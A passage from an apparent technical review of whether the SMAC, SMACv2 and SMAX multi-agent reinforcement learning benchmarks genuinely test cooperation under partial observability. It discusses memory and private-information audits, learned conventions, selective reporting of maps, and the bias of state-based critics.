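| 3m | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| SMACv2-style, 5 units | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| SMACv2-style, 10 units | 0.40 | 0.33 |
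| SMACv2-style, 20 units | 0.21 | 0.15 |

These results are the best evidence against the claim that SMAC is nearly fully observable. Surprisingly, however, memory helped most on 2s3z and 3s5z, where Ellis and colleagues found that MAPPO agents in SMAC did just as well with no observations. The gain is also about five times larger on 3s5z than on 3s_vs_5z, the reverse of what Samvelyan and colleagues found in SMAC. Memory evidently helps for different reasons in the two versions, or the experiments differ in some other way that matters. A small gain doesn't always mean that memory is unimportant, because a team that usually loses with or without memory has little to gain.

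The lack of weight sharing could be such a difference, since it greatly lowered Yu and colleagues' win rates on SMAC. The audit didn't share weights because sharing can complicate comparisons when agents have different roles. But most successful SMAC teams share weights, and the audit doesn't show whether memory would help them as much.

### What might the agents remember?

Memory could help for several reasons, and only some of them involve information that matters to a teammate.

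- **Units out of sight.** An agent could remember an enemy that has moved more than a sight range away. This is partial observability in the ordinary sense, and a teammate who can still see the enemy would know more.
- **Enemy targets.** SMAX's enemies tend to stick with a target, so an agent that remembers whom they have been chasing may be able to predict whom they will attack next. Nearby teammates could work this out for themselves.
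- **Weapons.** An agent in SMAC can use memory to keep track of when its own weapon will be ready. This is a weaker explanation in SMAX, where agents already observe what nearby units have just done.
- **Time.** An agent with memory can count timesteps, and the open-loop results on SMAC show that a clock can be valuable even if nothing important is hidden.

The audit's second criterion for useful memory is that actions depend on the history as well as the current observation. This criterion doesn't distinguish these cases, because an agent that only counted timesteps would meet it.

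It would be easy and useful to also test an agent without memory that receives the timestep, and another that receives the full state. If the timestep is enough to match an agent with memory, the memory was mostly tracking time. If only the full state is enough, the memory was probably making up for hidden information.

An earlier paper by the same group shows why the measure should be used with care. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) used SMAX as one of several examples to argue that benchmarks should demand more memory and attention to observations. They trained IPPO agents without shared weights on the five-unit SMACv2-style map, and agents with memory did much better than those without.

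They also estimated the mutual information between the agents' actions and their observations, and between the actions and the network's memory. With ten actions, either can be at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The estimates were about 22% of this maximum for observations and 33% for memory, compared with 69% and 32% in Hanabi. Tessera and colleagues conclude that there is room for environments that rely more on history. But the memory figures are nearly the same in both games, and in Hanabi the agents did just as well without memory. The reason may be that the network's memory also contains the current observation, so a link between memory and actions doesn't show that the past matters. The 2026 audit partly fixed this by measuring what the history adds once the current observation is known.

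### Private information on the SMAX maps

The audit's measure of private information flow exceeded its baseline on two of the three SMACv2-style maps and six of the nine original maps, the same proportion. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased information flow between agents as intended.

That is a harsh verdict on SMACv2 to base on only three maps, since one different result would have changed the share to a third or to all of them. The random armies and positions also weren't meant to hide information from teammates. EPO was designed for that, and none of the audit's SMACv2-style maps are EPO maps.

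The test for private information is also lenient. The researchers counted a result as meaningful if the real value was higher than the average value for shuffled actions, which would happen about half the time if real and shuffled data differed only by chance. They then took the highest value across the agents and four kinds of training (IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory). If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of passing, a scenario with no real effect would pass 94% of the time. The actual rate on the SMAX maps was lower, so shuffling probably isn't a neutral baseline, but the test is still easy to pass.

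Tessera and colleagues call the rule conservative because it counts a property as absent only when no agent shows it under any kind of training. One agent showing it under one kind of training is enough for the property to count as present.

Results in other games show that the measure can miss private information where it is plainly important and flag it where there is none. The first version of Overcooked is fully observable, so teammates have no private information about the game, but the measure still flagged one of its five layouts. The second version hides information from teammates by design, and the measure flagged nine of its 11 layouts, which Tessera and colleagues see as evidence that the measure works. But it didn't flag Hanabi, where each player sees the cards that a teammate needs to know about.

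The estimated effects on the SMAX maps were also small. For MAPPO agents with memory, a teammate's history explained about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about an agent's action in 5m_vs_6m and about 8% in 3s5z. Errors in estimating what each agent knew could easily produce numbers of this size.

Ellis and colleagues claimed that meaningful partial observability is minimal in SMAC, not that its agents see everything, so the result on memory doesn't contradict them. The result on private information would contradict them if the measure were reliable.

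### Smarter enemies and newer results

Some later work makes SMAC less predictable by changing the enemy. *MARPO* (2025) describes SMAC-Hard, a 2024 extension by Deng and colleagues, as a response to agents that overfit to a single type of opponent. Enemies in SMAC-Hard switch randomly between several scripts, and researchers can also train two teams against each other. *SLICR* (2026) trained its own enemy teams, froze them, and used them as a population of opponents. It also lists other extensions for fog of war, terrain, visibility and unit abilities.

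When the enemy's strategy varies, the agents also don't know which strategy it is following. This could be meaningful partial observability if one agent saw an early sign that its teammates couldn't see, such as two enemies splitting off to attack from behind. If all the agents saw the same signs, each could work out the strategy alone, and the battle would test only whether they can adapt. Running the EPO comparison, with and without shared sight of the enemies, would be one way to find out which is the case.

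Results on SMACv2 in 2026 leave more room for improvement than those on the original maps. In *MAGIC* (2026), a method that rewards agents for influencing their teammates, the average win rates over five training runs were:

| Battle | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z (SMAC) | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| corridor (SMAC) | 48.2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 5 Protoss against 5 (SMACv2) | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

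The SMACv2 battle was the hardest for all three methods. But MAPPO's 54.8% on corridor is far below the 98% or more Yu and colleagues reported in 2021, so tuning probably explains part of the low scores. MAPPO also beat QMIX on the Protoss battle, whereas QMIX generally did better in the original SMACv2 experiments.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports comparable win rates on SMACv2 for its new method and QMIX, although the new method earned slightly more reward. It attributes the similar win rates to SMAC's reward, which SMACv2 inherits and which suits QMIX's assumption that a better action by one agent never makes the team worse off. So SMACv2's random battles left this part of the coordination problem largely unchanged. The paper argues that total reward is the better measure when it disagrees with win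 rate, because the algorithms maximise reward. That seems wrong for a benchmark of battles, because if the reward can rise without more victories, the reward needs fixing.

Communication methods should benefit most if agents in SMACv2 need each other's observations, but one recent test was too short to show whether they do. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports SMACv2 results for communicating agents that had trained for far fewer timesteps than the QMIX and MAPPO teams they were compared with. It presents these results separately from its main SMAC results and describes them as a limitation. Researchers can also use the SMAC-Comm maps, which were built to test communication and which *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses alongside SMACv2.

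## What can results on SMAC prove about cooperation under partial observability?

Since 2022, several groups of researchers have argued, for different reasons, that a high win rate on SMAC is poor evidence that a method copes with partial observability. It can look like good evidence because SMAC is, according to Ellis and colleagues, a widely used test of algorithms for Dec-POMDPs, with more than 600 citations by the time SMACv2 appeared.

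### What the critics argue

Ellis and colleagues argued in 2022 that SMAC does not represent the challenges of Dec-POMDPs well. Their main evidence is that agents won on many maps without observations. The argument is strong for those maps but much weaker for the four where the researchers found no good open-loop policy.

Lyu and colleagues were more concerned with how such benchmarks had affected theory. They wrote in 2023 that popular benchmarks "often lack partial observability" and that researchers often overlook the theoretical problems with state-based critics. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of learning values from histories, which gives the state-based critic a practical advantage that can hide its bias. They also thought that later methods tended to adopt COMA's state-based critic because of its strong results on SMAC.

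The timing supports only part of this explanation. COMA dates from 2017, two years before SMAC, so SMAC can't have started the habit. It may well have kept the habit going, because a researcher who tried COMA's critic on SMAC would have seen good results and had little reason to look further.

Amato makes a narrower point, worded the same in 2024 and 2026, that state-based critics are unsound in general but can work well in nearly fully observable tasks such as SMAC. Amato traces their popularity to COMA and MADDPG, and to the intuition that true information about the state must help with partial observability. The 2026 introduction gives LICA (2020) as a later example. LICA gave its critic the state and its actors only observations, so that more of the state's information would reach the policy updates. Amato classes this critic as incorrect for the same reason as COMA's.

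### Agents that agree in advance

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues argued that agents trained together often succeed by learning conventions, simple agreements that let them ignore what they observe. They illustrated this with a small task, the Prediction Game. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict the other three agents' current actions. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

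This sounds like a demanding test of how well agents understand their teammates. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO agents on it, with and without memory. They also trained blind agents, which received neither observations nor their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four agents in each trained team with scripted ones. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs.

| Team | Memory | No memory | Blind, memory | Blind, no memory |
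|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that learned together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two of the four replaced by scripted agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents with memory scored 90% as much as their sighted counterparts, and those without memory scored 96% as much. Agents don't need observations to predict each other if they all follow a fixed pattern. For example, if all four always choose action 2 and predict that the others will too, every prediction is right. The trained agents did settle on fixed patterns of actions.

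The scripted agents cycle through the actions at a fixed pace, and each starts every episode at a random point in its cycle. Rewards fell by about half when they joined. Some of that drop may be unrelated to conventions, because the reward counts the whole team's predictions and the scripted agents may have predicted badly. The comparison along the bottom row is more informative. Sighted agents did no better than blind ones, and the confidence intervals of all four scores overlap. The sighted agents apparently hadn't learned to use their observations to work out what an unfamiliar partner was doing.

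Tessera and colleagues then used the same algorithm and kinds of network to train new agents alongside the scripted ones from the start. A scripted agent might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, so predicting its next switch requires remembering how long it has been playing the current action. Agents with memory learned to do this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the agents could have learned to use their observations all along, and that the problem is benchmarks that don't require it.

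A convention is legitimate, however, because a Dec-POMDP lets a team agree on its policies before it acts, and "shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range" is a sensible agreement. SMAC also trains and tests the same team, so it wasn't meant to measure how agents cope with new partners. The Prediction Game shows that a high score can come from an agreement that makes observations unnecessary. It doesn't show that this happens on SMAC, because Tessera and colleagues didn't test the original maps in that study. For those maps, they rely on the open-loop results of Ellis and colleagues, so their argument has the same four exceptions.

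### Choosing the maps

Claims based on SMAC also depend on which maps a paper reports. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022. Many used only one environment, such as SMAC. The review counts 23 SMAC maps, with no agreed set that every paper must use, and papers typically reported only a few. Researchers could therefore run many maps and report the ones that favored their method.

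Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data that Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019 to show how much the choice of maps could matter. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN. They then compared the two on only six maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc), a selection similar in size and range of difficulty to those in many papers. On these maps, QMIX's performance advantage disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster.

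The median win rates from 2019 averaged 65% for QMIX and 53% for VDN across all 14 maps, but 58% for QMIX and 59% for VDN on these six maps. The six include the only two maps where VDN had the higher median and none of the five where QMIX led by more than three points. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who wanted a particular result would have many selections to search through.

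The choice of maps matters just as much for claims about hidden information. One paper could report results on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, where MAPPO agents without observations did as well as those with them. Another could report results on 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where Ellis and colleagues found no good open-loop policy. Both sets would count as SMAC results, but only the second gives much reason to think the agents used what they saw.

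Gorsane and colleagues recommend that environment designers fix a compulsory set of maps and researchers test on more than one environment. A fixed set would prevent selective reporting, but it wouldn't make SMAC a better test of partial observability if most maps in the set were like 3s5z.

They also worry that researchers have overfitted to SMAC. They take the term from Whiteson and colleagues, who in 2011 called a method overfitted to an environment if it does well there but poorly across the range of tasks it is meant for. A method meant for teams whose members hold important private information could overfit to SMAC in this sense even if its designers honestly reported results on all 14 maps.

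### How recent papers use SMAC

The 2025 and 2026 papers cited in earlier sections are too few to show what most researchers do, but they differ in how carefully they treat SMAC's limits. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* still cites SMAC's "severe partial observability" as a reason to give agents memory. *MAGIC* reports results on both SMAC and SMACv2, which helps with the problem of predictable battles but does little about the problem of private information. For experiments in which agents had to depend on each other's observations, *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, both from 2026, used maps that other researchers had built for that purpose.

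In the most direct discussion of these limits, a 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues warn that some popular benchmarks may make progress look greater than it is, because agents can succeed without the reasoning that Dec-POMDPs are supposed to require. But the SMAC-style maps were among the better ones by their measures, since memory helped on all 12 of them and on only four of the other 25 scenarios. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the audit's general conclusion as a finding about SMAC in particular.

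### Winning as evidence of coping with hidden information

Suppose a new method wins 95% of its battles on SMAC. To conclude that it handles partial observability well, we need the premise that a method which handled it badly would have won much less often. We can write the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{high win rate} \mid \text{handles hidden information well})}{P(\text{high win rate} \mid \text{handles it badly})}.$$

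If we start with even odds that a method handles hidden information well, and a high win rate is 9 times as likely when it does as when it doesn't, then a high win rate should make us 90% confident that it does. If a high win rate is equally likely either way, we learn nothing from it. On 3s5z the two likelihoods must be close to equal, because MAPPO agents did just as well with no observations at all.

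A high win rate is better evidence of cooperation under partial observability on maps such as corridor, where agents probably have to use their observations. Even there, winning may only require reacting to nearby enemies, which a method can do well without being good at remembering or inferring what it can't see. The best evidence comes from maps like 1o2r_vs_4r, where the Roaches need to know what only the Overseer can see, so agents that win often have probably shared information.

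Most papers make a comparative claim, for example that a new method beats QMIX by ten points because it handles partial observability better. The explanation holds only if the ten points didn't come from something else. On SMAC they easily could have, since differences in tuning can change QMIX's score by far more than that.

A fairer test would vary how much is hidden and leave everything else alone. The EPO challenge makes this possible, because its setting $p$ controls how likely agents are to see an enemy that a teammate saw first. Let $g(p)$ be the new method's win rate minus QMIX's at that setting, and compare

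$$g(0) - g(1).$$

If the new method leads by ten points at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, its advantage probably has little to do with hidden information. If it leads by 30 points at $p = 0$ and by ten at $p = 1$, the claim is much more believable. But both methods might win nearly every battle at $p = 1$, which would shrink the gap there and exaggerate the difference between the two settings. Battles that neither method wins more than about 80% of the time at $p = 1$ would be safer.

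### Trusting a state-based critic elsewhere

We can infer that a critic that trains good teams on SMAC is safe to use on another task only if that task shares whatever kept the critic's bias small on SMAC, and tasks like Dec-Tiger and Heaven-Hell clearly don't.

The premise can fail even when the new task is another version of SMAC. In EPO, whether an agent can see a nearby enemy depends on a random draw earlier in the battle. Two battles can therefore have every unit in the same place with the same health but differ in what the Marines can see. In one, Marine 2 saw enemy 1 first and can see it now. In the other, Marine 3 saw it first and Marine 2 can't see it. Marine 2 will probably behave differently in the two battles, but if the global state doesn't record the results of the draws, a state-based critic has to give both the same value. It would also give no credit to a Marine whose movement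 revealed the enemy's position to its teammates.

Lyu and colleagues advise against state-based critics in partially observable tasks that require agents to actively gather information. Before training, one can check whether a good team would sometimes act mainly to gain information, such as by listening at a door or walking to the priest. If so, a state-based critic is risky, however well it did on SMAC.

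### Reading observability off the critic's success

The success of state-based critics on SMAC does not show that SMAC is nearly fully observable. These critics work well in nearly fully observable tasks, but they can also work well in other tasks. For example, a state-based critic does little harm in the task where two agents must meet on a grid without seeing each other.

Amato also lists tasks where remembering the past doesn't help because observations aren't very informative or the task is too hard to solve. If no method can solve a task, every critic leads to the same poor score, so a biased critic can look as good as any other. Other features of SMAC, such as its repetitive battles and its short, easily learned state, could also explain a good score even if agents lacked information that mattered.

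Amato reasons from SMAC's observability to the critic's success, not the other way around. The evidence that SMAC is nearly fully observable has to come from elsewhere: the overlap between the agents' views, the experiments with wider sight ranges, and the finding of Lyu and colleagues that on some maps distant units rarely affect decisions. That finding is more limited than Amato's claim, which covers SMAC as a whole.

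### What SMAC can still measure

SMAC may still be useful, because hidden information is not the only difficulty worth testing. Ellis and colleagues, who criticize the benchmark, acknowledge that its battles may require sequences of actions that are hard to discover, even if agents can then largely repeat the same sequence in every battle.

Credit assignment is one difficulty that would remain if every agent could see the whole map. In 27m_vs_30m, one Marine's shot adds about 0.065 points to the team's reward. Suppose each of its 26 teammates has a 50% chance of landing a shot in the same timestep, independently of the others. The teammates' total then varies with a standard deviation of

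$$0.065 \times \sqrt{26 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

points, more than two and a half times the effect of the Marine's own shot. An algorithm has to detect that small effect through all the noise. SMAC's shaped reward makes this easier than it might be, because it pays for damage immediately instead of only for the win.

The agents also have to choose compatible actions at the same moment. If two Marines face two enemies that each have 6 health left, and each Marine picks a target at random, they waste a shot half the time. They need a rule that sends them to different targets, such as "the Marine on the left shoots the enemy on the left". Seeing more wouldn't give them that rule. Tessera and colleagues found some evidence that trained teams coordinate like this. On four of the nine original maps in SMAX, agents' simultaneous actions were related beyond what their current observations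 explained. The test was as lenient as their others, so this is only weak evidence.

Some tactics are also hard to find. In corridor, a single Zealot that blocks the passage achieves little unless its teammates do the same, so a team exploring at random will rarely see the tactic work. The map is a serious test of exploration whether or not the Zealots can see everything.

The main obstacle to using SMAC for these purposes is that final win rates have little room left to improve. Learning speed can still distinguish methods that all end up winning. Gorsane and colleagues recommend a standard budget of 2 million timesteps for algorithms like QMIX that learn repeatedly from stored battles, 20 million for algorithms like MAPPO that don't, and ten training runs for each method. If one method finds corridor's blocking tactic in half as many timesteps as another under those conditions, it is probably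 better at exploration, which would be worth knowing even if SMAC had no hidden information.
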